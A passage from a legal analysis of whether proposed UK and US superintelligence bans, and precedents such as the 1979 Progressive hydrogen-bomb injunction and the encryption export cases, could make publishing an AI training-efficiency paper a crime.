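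The Serious Crime Act 2007 created wider English offences, which apply even if nobody commits the main crime. Section 44 covers a person who does something capable of helping a crime and intends it to help. A court may not infer that intention merely because the help was foreseeable. The section would therefore make an author who secretly wants a superintelligence guilty, but not colleagues who wanted cheaper models.

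Section 45 is more dangerous for researchers because it requires belief instead of intention. It covers a person who believes that a crime will be committed and that their act will help. An author who is convinced that some company will defy the ban and find the new method useful could be guilty, while one who thinks superintelligence is impossible would not be guilty under this section. So authors who take the warnings most seriously would run the greatest legal risk by publishing. They could still argue under section 50 that publishing was reasonable. A court would have to weigh their purpose, which would help them, against the seriousness of the crime they expected.

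American law is more lenient towards people who offer the same thing to everyone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting Islamic State use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no closer connection to the attack. The case was civil, but the Court drew on the criminal law of aiding. A free paper on a public server is likewise offered to everyone on the same terms.

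New York has a separate crime, criminal facilitation. The defendant must believe it probable that they are helping a person who intends to commit a crime, must provide the means or opportunity, and must in fact help that person commit a felony. The university group might think it likely that someone will misuse the method. To convict, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a belief about an unknown reader meets the first requirement.

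A prosecutor who charged the group with causing a superintelligence would face another obstacle, because other people must first read the method, test it in larger models, pay for a training run and decide to break the law. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed a drug supplier's manslaughter conviction because the adult who died had freely chosen to inject the heroin. The company's free choice would similarly protect the group from a charge of causing the result. That choice would be a weaker answer to a charge of helping, since every accomplice helps somebody who makes a free choice.

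### Offences that target information

Legislatures sometimes avoid these obstacles by making it a crime to hold or share certain information. Two British offences and a German one do this in different ways.

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The prosecutor does not have to prove a terrorist aim. In 2009 the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature is designed to give practical assistance to terrorists, so it does not cover a street map, even though a bomber might use one. The Lords also held that a prisoner who had collected material on explosives to provoke prison staff had no reasonable excuse. In 2019 Parliament widened the offence to cover viewing such material online, and expressly recognised academic research and journalism as excuses. A defendant who produces some evidence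 of an excuse must be acquitted unless the prosecutor disproves it beyond reasonable doubt.

Section 80 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lets ministers ban the disclosure of information about enriching uranium, which can produce material for nuclear weapons. They did so through regulations made in 2004. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took secret designs for enrichment machines home, where they helped Pakistan build a bomb.

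Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, covers passwords and computer programs used to prepare crimes such as breaking into computers. Security specialists objected that they need the same tools to test their defences. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because it read the law as not putting them at risk of prosecution. It said the law covers a program only if someone made or altered it with the intention of committing such crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible. It isn't enough that a criminal could use the program.

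| Law | Act | Mental element | Defence | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowing what kind of information it is | Reasonable excuse, including academic research and journalism | 15 years |
| UK Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, section 80 | Disclosing uranium-enrichment information or items that the regulations cover | None stated in the section | Exceptions and official permission, through regulations | 7 years |
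| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Making, obtaining or distributing access codes, or programs whose purpose is a data crime | Intending to prepare such a crime, or knowingly accepting that one will follow | Giving up the plan voluntarily and averting the danger | 2 years |

A law modelled on section 58 would probably spare the example paper. Its method would be useful to someone building a superintelligence, but most of its users would be lawful developers, so it is closer to the street map than to a bomb manual. Its authors would also have the academic excuse. A separate British offence, in the Terrorism Act 2006, covers distributing material useful to terrorists and has no express academic exception. But it requires intention or recklessness, and it covers practical information only if that information was included wholly or mainly to help terrorists.

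A German-style law would not cover the group's written explanations, because section 202c does not. It would not cover the code either, because the researchers wrote it to train models cheaply and said so.

Under a law modelled on section 80, by contrast, the group's good intentions would be little help if regulations banned the disclosure of methods that cut training computation. This kind of offence would best carry out MIRI's ban on publishing. Such an offence works for uranium partly because few people know how to enrich it and most of them work under secrecy rules, whereas thousands of people do AI research, many of them students.

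### The facilitation offence in ControlAI's draft

The British bill on superintelligence takes none of these forms. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement and credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. The draft never mentions scientific publication. Whether it applies to authors depends on general words it does not define, such as "activities" and "facilitate".

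The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Section 7 creates two offences. One is intentional and covers activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" such a system. The other covers activities carried out with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either.

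Two kinds of work automatically count as designed to facilitate. One is work meant to materially improve a "precursor skill": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. The example paper is about the cost of training and was not designed to improve any of these skills. A prosecutor could reply that cheaper training improves all of them at once, but that would be an effect of the method, not what it was designed for.

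The other kind is work on a "precursor accelerant". Section 6 defines this as a scientific or technological objective that would be expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, and that ministers have listed in regulations. The only one that ministers must list is automated AI research, meaning AI systems that substantially conduct research without a person specifying or approving each main stage in advance. The university researchers would be safe because they came up with their method themselves, but a group that published a system able to invent training methods by itself would be at risk.

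Ministers could later add cheaper training to the list if both Houses of Parliament approved. The case against the example paper would then be strong. Research on the listed objective would count as designed to facilitate superintelligence, whatever the researchers wanted, and the prosecutor might have to prove only that they did it deliberately. Section 7(3) also rules out their most likely defences: that they intended the research to bring benefits, that they followed a voluntary code, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Section 14, which does not mention facilitating, would also make the same research an offence.

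Even then, the authors could argue that publishing was lawful because an accelerant is an objective, and the group had already reached it when it posted the paper. This argument might protect a journal editor who had no part in the research, but it would do little for the authors, because a prosecutor could charge them with the research itself.

### Recklessness in ControlAI's draft

Without that regulation, a prosecutor would probably charge the group with recklessness, which section 8 defines more widely than English courts normally do. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys who had lit newspapers behind a shop without realising that the fire could spread. Since then, a defendant has normally had to be aware of the risk. Under ControlAI's draft, a person would be reckless if they failed to give due consideration to a substantial risk and a reasonable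 person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have gone ahead. An author could therefore be guilty without ever having thought about superintelligence.

The draft also makes the risk easier to prove. A court must presume a substantial risk if the defendant's activities resulted in, or are "materially connected with", a material improvement in a precursor skill. If a leading company adopted the group's method and its next model was much better at hacking, the prosecutor would argue that the paper is materially connected with the improvement. The authors would answer that the company used dozens of methods and several times more computation than before, and that nobody can tell which of them produced the hacking ability.

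It is unclear whether the authors could rebut the presumption. Another presumption in section 8, about breaking the official safety rules for developers, can expressly be rebutted by evidence to the contrary, but this one has no such wording. English courts would probably let the authors rebut it, because they try to read statutes consistently with the presumption of innocence. The draft also does not define "material improvement" for this purpose. It defines "material" only for the section on safety rules, as an improvement that an expert evaluator would consider meaningful.

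Even with the presumption, the prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable researcher would not have published. The prosecutor could point out that the method saves two thirds of the computation, that several companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, and that the group posted working code for anyone to use. A jury might decide that a careful researcher would at least have asked someone about the danger. The defence could answer that almost everyone in the field publishes such work, that the group had tested only small models, and that another team might have found the method within months. Much would depend on how the field reacted to the ban. If journals and universities began refusing papers on efficiency, a group that published anyway would find it hard to call its behaviour reasonable.

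The safety rules are a further legal risk for researchers who train models. Ministers would have to make regulations on precautions, including filtering out training data that could improve a precursor skill. If a developer broke the rules and the breach was materially connected with the risk, a court could infer recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The regulations would have to keep the burden proportionate to the risk, so a university training small models ought to face light duties.

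### Contributors and publishers

Under section 22, an individual who is partly responsible for someone else's offence, or who takes part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" it, would count as having committed it too. If a British company built a banned system with the group's method, a prosecutor could argue that the researchers had taken part in activities that contributed to the offence.

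The section contains a defence, but defendants would have to show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that their activities might do so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The university researchers could show that they had no such intention. They would have trouble with the other two requirements, because anyone who follows the debate knows that a better training method might help an illegal project, and not publishing is an obvious way to avoid that.

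A court might not read the section so literally. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. She was guilty on a literal reading of the drugs law, but the House of Lords quashed her conviction because Parliament had not clearly excluded the need for a guilty mind. Judges could similarly limit section 22 to people who join the builder's own project. However, the section already has a defence for people without guilty knowledge, which suggests that its drafters meant defendants to prove their innocence. Adding a sentence to the section stating that publishing research does not by itself amount to taking part would remove the doubt.

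The draft has no special protection for journals, conference organisers or the servers that host papers and code. An editor who had read the reviews of the example paper would know much more about it than the operators of a server that receives hundreds of papers a day, and the test of recklessness depends partly on what each knew. The operators would be in a worse position if someone warned them about a particular paper, because a court must consider any failure to act on warnings.

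Section 26 would allow the government to act before publication. The Home Secretary could order a person to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that the person was likely to break the law and that the activity might contribute to superintelligence. The section does not require a judge's approval or limit how long the order can last. Ignoring the order without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison. The draft mentions the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights only in its definition of manipulation, to exclude protected opinions that an AI persuades people to express. British courts would still have to consider the Convention in a case about a paper.

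### Penalties and territory

An individual convicted under section 7 or section 14 could face life in prison. Judges would have to consider the person's role and control over the activities, any precautions they had taken and whether they had cooperated. These factors would favour a university researcher over a company's chief executive. A university would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

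After a conviction, the court must also order relevant "artefacts" forfeited and normally destroyed. These include source code, research records, technical documentation and copies, but material needed as evidence or for an investigation is exempt. The group could object that the definition covers only things used or produced in developing a superintelligence, and that it has not developed one. If the court disagreed, the group would lose its notebooks, even though the method was already public.

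The draft bill would give ministers six months after it becomes law to set up a system for reporting accidental results without fear of prosecution. The system would protect only people who had taken the prescribed precautions, and it would encourage them to report to the government rather than publish.

Under section 38, the activities must take place in the United Kingdom, meaning that a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps must happen there. A French group that posted the example paper from Paris would commit no offence. A British group could be guilty under section 7 even if the only company likely to use its method were in California, because its own research and publishing took place in Britain. But section 22 would probably not apply, since a company working wholly abroad would commit no offence under the British law for the group to contribute to.

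A foreigner can commit the crime by directing or "materially influencing" activities in Britain. In principle a prosecutor could argue that an influential paper materially influences them. The draft lists factors a court may consider, such as funding decisions, control of staff and approval of technical objectives, and these fit a manager much better than an author.

### What happened to the British bill

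Sobel's bill appears to follow ControlAI's draft closely. The group published the draft the day before the bill was introduced, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The definition of superintelligence that Out-Law quoted from the bill differs from the draft's by only a few letters, though this does not prove that every clause matches. MPs who use the ten-minute rule often introduce little more than a title and print the full text later, so the clauses on facilitation and recklessness could still change.

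The House of Commons was due to consider the bill at second reading on 13 November 2026, according to Stan. There is no known report of a debate. Such bills commonly go undebated. They usually come after others on a Friday, and once time has run out, a single MP can block one by calling out "Object". According to Out-Law, bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, partly because they lack government support.

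### Whether the American bill reaches a paper

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493, would punish people for what they do with AI systems. According to Reason, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six precursor traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The others include the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers and, according to Roll Call, to modify the system's own functions.

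The example paper is not a system, and its code becomes part of one only when somebody supplies data and chips and trains a model, so a prosecutor would need a broad meaning of "develop". An engineer who designs the training method for a company's banned model surely helps to develop it, even without training it, and the prosecutor could argue that the university group did the same work for free. But the engineer works on a particular system, while the group wrote for whoever might read the paper.

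American judges also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman who had got rid of undersized fish was convicted under a law against destroying any "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Four of the nine justices decided that the phrase meant objects that store information, and a fifth agreed on narrower grounds that it did not include fish. A court could easily read "develop" narrowly too, so that it does not cover writing a paper.

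"Fund" is even less likely to cover an author, who normally receives money, but it could cover the people who pay. A foundation that financed the training of a system with a listed trait would be at risk, whereas one that paid for the example paper would be funding research on small models. If a grant paid for both a paper and a large trained model, the model could put the funder at risk.

The word "possess" may be the greatest threat to researchers. The sponsors' press release, quoted by Reason, says today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. If that is right, a scientist who downloads an open model to study it could already possess a banned system. A paper could also change the legal status of other people's models. Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence to include a system that someone could "easily" modify to match or exceed human abilities across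 many tasks. If researchers published an easy way to make that modification, a previously lawful model might become prohibited, even though the researchers had built nothing.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. With the example paper's method, a developer could train a model that used to need 10^25 operations using about 3.3 × 10^24, which is below the limit. According to the summary, anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause would face penalties. An author who published a guide to building frontier models just under the federal threshold might be guilty of that. The university group wanted a cheaper model and was nowhere near the threshold, so it was not trying to circumvent the pause.

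Anyone who deliberately helps another person commit a federal crime can already be guilty as an accomplice, so the bill does not need a facilitation clause to reach a researcher who knowingly works for an illegal project. Covering recklessness would add much less liability for authors than it does in the British draft. The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations, according to Reason, and American courts usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company could violate the ban recklessly by training a model despite clear signs that it would develop a listed trait. An author who ignored the risk that a reader would train such a model has not developed, possessed, funded or deployed the reader's system, and reckless help is not enough to make someone an accomplice.

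The summary compares the bill's 20-year maximum sentence with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It mentions no separate crime of publishing AI research, but Congress could add one, as it did for nuclear secrets and, in a different statute, for some bomb-making instructions.

According to Reason, Casar called for a narrower law in an interview released on 11 November. He wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. A ban on such systems would not affect most papers. If the bill instead banned research towards them, the group that published an AI able to invent training methods would be among the first at risk, but the university group could still post its paper.

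## The hydrogen-bomb article of 1979: a court stops publication

If Congress made it a crime to publish AI research, the closest American model would be the law on nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government used that law to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The article was based on unclassified material and interviews.

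### An article from open sources

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1978 he was lecturing to opponents of nuclear power and thought a model of a warhead would hold their attention, so he set out to learn what was inside one. Morland (2005) later told a law-school symposium that he had questioned physics students, read encyclopaedia articles and interviewed five prominent experts, but none of the experts both knew the secret and was willing to help. *The Progressive* gave him $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. A veteran of the wartime bomb project then let slip a remark that allowed him to piece together what he had learned.

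Whether all of this counts as open research is debatable. The Christian Science Monitor's review of Morland's 1981 book about the case credited public sources but also "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists".

The magazine wanted a legal fight. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, thought official secrecy about the bomb was oppressive and ineffective. According to Morland, Knoll and the managing editor, Samuel Day, said the article would make a great test case and promised to challenge any censorship all the way to the Supreme Court, and to defy the court if they lost.

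The government learned of the article after Day showed the drawings to a professor at MIT, who forwarded them to Washington. On 27 February 1979 the magazine delivered the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and on 9 March a court issued a temporary order blocking publication.

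### The law the government used

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. According to Arvin Quist's history, *Security Classification of Information*, it kept the wartime project's rigid controls on information about the bomb. The version in force in 1979, and still today, dates from 1954. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category when officials find that it can be published "without undue risk" and declassify it.

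*AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, explains that Restricted Data, unlike most government secrets, is secret without an official having to classify it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret".

The main crime, *Communication of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, applies to "whoever" has such information, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes it to anyone. A person who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. A person who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used in one of those ways faces up to ten years. Morland wanted nuclear disarmament and could hardly have been guilty of the more serious offence, but the lesser one does not depend on what the author wants. A separate offence covers officials, contractors and their employees, whether or not they expect any harm.

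Prosecutors have brought these charges against insiders who tried to sell secrets. In 2022 a court sentenced Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, to more than 19 years in prison for trying to sell submarine-reactor designs to a foreign country.

The U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to engage" in a violation of the Act. Congress did not mention newspapers or publishing in that section. The government was using a general enforcement power to block publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, so it had to satisfy the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press.

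The Supreme Court had left little room for court orders against publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it struck down a state law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. It added that a government at war might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". That remark is the source of the national-security exception, although the case had nothing to do with war.

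Forty years later the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* obtained a classified history of the Vietnam War, the Pentagon Papers, and the government asked the courts to stop them from printing it. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. The majority did not agree on a test, but the one lawyers have since quoted most comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

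### How the judge weighed two possible mistakes

Judge Robert Warren heard the case in Milwaukee on 26 March. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore for the government that the main ideas in the manuscript were not in the public literature. Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, became the chief witness for the other side.

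In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because making the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. As an example of a dead end, he cited a French team in the late 1930s that left something basic out of its equation for a nuclear chain reaction, which no physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to Warren that the remaining secrets were still worth keeping. To the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually, he answered that time can matter, as when Hitler's rockets came too late to change the war.

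Warren then compared the two mistakes a court could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. Because of this "disparity of risk", Warren gave more weight to a small chance of permanent catastrophe than to the certain loss of some technical passages. He thought the public did not need those passages to debate nuclear policy, and the magazine could print the rest.

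People often reason this way about rare disasters, but Warren did not estimate the probability, even roughly. For the article to cause a nuclear war, a government would have to read it, build a bomb sooner because of it, and then use the bomb or provoke someone else to use one. Any of these steps might not happen. Without an estimate of the probability, the same argument would justify suppressing almost anything that could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe.

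Judge Warren also applied Stewart's test loosely. Stewart had asked whether damage would "surely" follow, while Warren relied on a "likelihood" of injury. One of his formal findings says that the damage "will result", but it describes that damage as "accelerating the capacity" of other countries to make the weapon. So the harm he found direct and immediate was that other countries could make the bomb sooner, even though any explosion lay in the future. A court that accepted this reasoning could treat a paper that speeds up AI in the same way.

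Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not settle the matter. Those documents were historical, between three and twenty years old. The government had shown little danger in them beyond embarrassment. A specific statute covered the hydrogen-bomb article, and Warren called this the most vital difference. Yet he also wrote that the danger would have justified an order even without a statute.

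The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, warning that similar conflicts would arise over other technologies such as genetic engineering. Judge Warren was uneasy enough to propose five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reported at the time that the attempt failed. Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts until a full trial.

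### Six months of secrecy

The injunction also limited what the defendants could say in public. Knoll told MPR (1979), a public radio network, that he could not discuss the article's specific contents or confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case to the public. Knoll, Day and Morland had also declined security clearances, so their own lawyers could not tell them everything the government was arguing. Morland did not find out which three concepts the government's case rested on until it was over.

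Meanwhile, other people looked for the secret. Joe Manning, a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, searched public libraries and published what he found. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union discovered a weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. Officials had declassified it by mistake, as they had a second report that both sides agreed revealed all three concepts.

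The defendants asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already out. He refused on 15 June. He held that releasing the reports through a clerical error had not legally put them in the public domain, and that the press articles were too speculative to count. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports during the several years when anyone could. The ruling let the government forbid a magazine to print ideas that had been available to visitors in a government library, on the ground that only Morland had explained all of them accurately and in detail.

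On 2 July the Supreme Court declined to order a faster hearing of the appeal because the magazine's side had taken almost three months over its brief, according to the ruling on FindLaw (1979). A dissent argued that appeal courts should review an injunction against publication without unnecessary delay, regardless of who had caused the delay.

The case ended because of Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who had followed it closely. In August he circulated an open letter to Senator Charles Percy that reconstructed the secret. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September, and the next day the government announced it was dropping the case. Morland says the decision surprised everyone, because the letter contained obvious errors. According to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, government lawyers also admitted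 that some of what they had filed with the court in secret was more sensitive than the article.

*The Progressive* published the article unchanged in its November issue. A month later it printed a full page of Morland's corrections, because some of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong.

### What the case decided

The case settled very little law. To issue a preliminary injunction, Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, and no trial followed. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Wisconsin, dismissed the appeals on 1 October without ruling on them. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but Parker (2009) notes in an encyclopaedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that this one still serves as a precedent in disputes over classification.

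Prosecutors charged nobody, so no court has decided whether the "reason to believe" crime can constitutionally apply to a publisher who worked out the information independently.

### Defenders and critics of the order

James Goodale, the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers dispute, attacked the government's theory three days before the hearing. In *‘Born Classified’* (1979), he pointed out that the theory did not require proof that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government. In the earlier dispute, everyone had agreed that the documents were leaked official secrets.

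Four scientists made the technical case against the order in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). The book is about what they call an unprecedented attempt to stop a journalist from publishing a design gathered from unclassified material. One of the four, Theodore Postol, had given evidence for the magazine.

Some scholars have defended the idea behind the order. The constitutional lawyer Cass Sunstein argued in the 1980s that governments should have more room to control technical data with military uses, because such data lies far from the political debate that the First Amendment mainly protects. Stewart Harris, in *The First Amendment and the End of the World* (2007), would also allow restrictions, but only on "catastrophically dangerous information". He would require a warrant before the government seized anything and a quick court review afterwards. A quick review would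 have mattered in 1979, when the order lasted for about six months and no appeal court ruled on it.

Warren and Sunstein both assume that technical detail adds little to public argument, but Morland disagrees. He used his corrected diagram to match each part of the bomb with the company that made it, and says that within a few years activists had driven all those contractors out of the business. This probably gives the activists too much credit, since the best-known factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, stopped production after a federal raid over environmental crimes. Still, the campaign did use details that Warren thought campaigners could do without.

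Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. Warren's supporters can answer that governments would not announce that they had used it, and that a risk can be worth avoiding even if the disaster never happens.

### How AI differs from the hydrogen bomb

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments may need to restrict publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, and lists the born-secret rule and prior restraint among the precedents that researchers should study. The 1979 case is a weaker precedent for AI in several ways, although one or two differences favour a ban.

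Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act 25 years before Morland's article, but it has passed nothing like it for AI. A government that wanted to stop the example paper today would have to rely on Warren's remark that the danger alone would have been enough to justify stopping publication, which no higher court has endorsed. Officials can still ask researchers to hold back voluntarily. In 2026 several AI companies told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did, according to the Axios column *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

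Congress could pass an AI secrecy law, but it would have trouble defining the secrets as narrowly as the nuclear statute does, because far more people work on AI than on nuclear weapons and many of them cannot tell which of their results will matter. Warren held that the nuclear statute was not vague "as applied to this case", where the subject was plainly a weapon. A student who finds a better way to order training data would have a much stronger argument that an AI secrecy law was vague.

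The government had also invented the bomb design it was trying to protect. Because Morland had worked independently, this did not change the law that applied to him, but it made the case far easier to argue. Officials could compare his article with the real design and tell the judge in secret what he had got right. They have no secret description of a superintelligence to compare with the example paper, so they would know only what the university group had written.

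In 1979, a country that knew every detail in the article still needed special nuclear material and factories. This barrier weakened the case for censorship, because the article alone could do little, but it also made secrecy more likely to buy time. Large clusters of chips are a similar barrier for AI. The example paper lowers that barrier by cutting the computation needed to a third, whereas nothing Morland wrote made uranium cheaper. On this point, a supporter of a publishing ban has a better argument than the government had against the magazine.

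Finally, everyone in the courtroom knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built and roughly what it would do to a city. They disagreed only about how much one article would help someone build one. With superintelligence, experts disagree about whether it would be catastrophic, and nobody knows which advances lead to it or how many remain. A judge would struggle to call the damage from any one paper direct and immediate, especially if another group would have published the same method six months later. But a judge who accepted MIRI's prediction would see an even greater disparity of risk than Warren did, because human extinction is worse than one more nuclear power. The outcome would depend largely on how much proof of the danger the court required, and Warren's opinion offers little guidance on that because nobody disputed the danger in 1979.

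The case is less favourable to a ban when it comes to timing. The government stopped the article because the magazine had sent it to Washington in advance and announced a publication date. AI researchers give no such notice. Even so, one letter in a small newspaper was enough to end the case.

### What a "born secret" rule for AI methods would cover

If Congress copied the nuclear definition, it would make secret all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of superintelligence. Because nobody knows how to build superintelligence, officials could argue that this phrase covers almost any method for making models more capable, or almost none. A usable statute would have to name the methods, as MIRI's draft treaty tries to do.

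If the definition of secret data included methods that reduce training computation, the example paper's result would become secret when the group's first successful test finished, before anyone had written it up, and the group would need permission to discuss its own work. The crime is communicating the data "to any individual or person", so a researcher who described the result to a colleague or taught it to a class could commit the same crime as one who posted the code.

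The nuclear law's mental element would do little to protect people who publish AI research, because it requires only reason to believe that the data will give "any foreign nation" an advantage. A bomb design gives a foreign government an obvious military advantage, but a cheaper way to train models also gives some advantage to every country with a computer industry, as any competent author knows. Unless Congress changed the law's wording, almost anyone who openly published an efficiency method could be guilty.

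Officials could release harmless results, as they do under the nuclear law, but they would have far more results to review, and every paper would stay secret until they cleared it. *Article VIII* of MIRI's first draft gives this job to the Research Controls division, which would also answer researchers' questions about what the restrictions cover. A large staff could do this work quickly for a few dozen companies but would have difficulty doing it for every university.

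A much narrower rule would be easier to defend. Congress could require secrecy only for measurements from training runs above a set size, which are the AI results most likely to stay secret. The few organisations able to do such runs would know the rule applied to them. The university group could still publish, but so could anyone else who found a cheaper method with small models.

Princeton CITP argues that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could already cover AI models that handle nuclear-weapon information, because such information is Restricted Data wherever it originates. If a researcher testing a model got it to produce a genuine weapon design, publishing that design could be a crime even in a paper about AI safety, though publishing the method used to train the model would not be.

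## The encryption cases: licences for publishing code

Officials could ask a court to stop the hydrogen-bomb article only because the magazine had sent them a copy. Under a licensing rule, the government doesn't have to rely on such luck, because authors must get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the United States applied such a rule to encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The software had grown out of the open research that the NSA had tried to review before publication around 1980. An engineer, a graduate student and a law professor each sued for the right to publish code without a licence. The government loosened the rule before any of them won a final judgment.

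### Software on the Munitions List

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which goods count as military. The State Department kept the US Munitions List, which included software that could keep information secret alongside tanks, body armour and radar. Anyone who sent a listed item abroad needed a licence, and wilfully exporting one without a licence was punishable by up to ten years in prison. Officials wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption because it would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence.

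It was hard to publish a program on the internet without also exporting it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

At the end of 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose new rules explicitly covered the internet. Putting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the author took precautions to keep them out. Other software was exempt if it had been published or came from fundamental research, but these exemptions did not apply to encryption software. Printed code was exempt, though officials reserved the right to control pages that a scanner could easily read.

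### Karn's book and disk

Phil Karn, a network engineer, thought the distinction between paper and disk was ridiculous and decided to challenge it. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book included source code, the program text that people write and read, for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that its rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a "defense article", and he lost two appeals to more senior officials.

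In March 1996, Judge Richey (1996) ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision that an item belonged on the list, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code. But he found that the government controlled the disk because of what it would help foreigners do, not because of any ideas it expressed. Courts call such a restriction content-neutral and review it under a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. The restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not limit speech more than that interest requires.

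Karn argued that the control was pointless because foreigners could already get the ciphers from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this because he held that judging harm to national security was the President's job. The university group in the example would want to argue similarly that another team would soon have published the same saving, but a judge who followed Richey would not consider that argument.

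Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. Much of that effort has since disappeared. AI systems can now write a working program from a description of a method, so requiring a licence to publish an AI paper's code but not its text might achieve little.

An appeal court sent Karn's case back to the lower court after control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department. In January 2000, before a new ruling, the government effectively freed publicly available encryption source code for export, and Karn let the court dismiss his case. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

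### Bernstein's cipher

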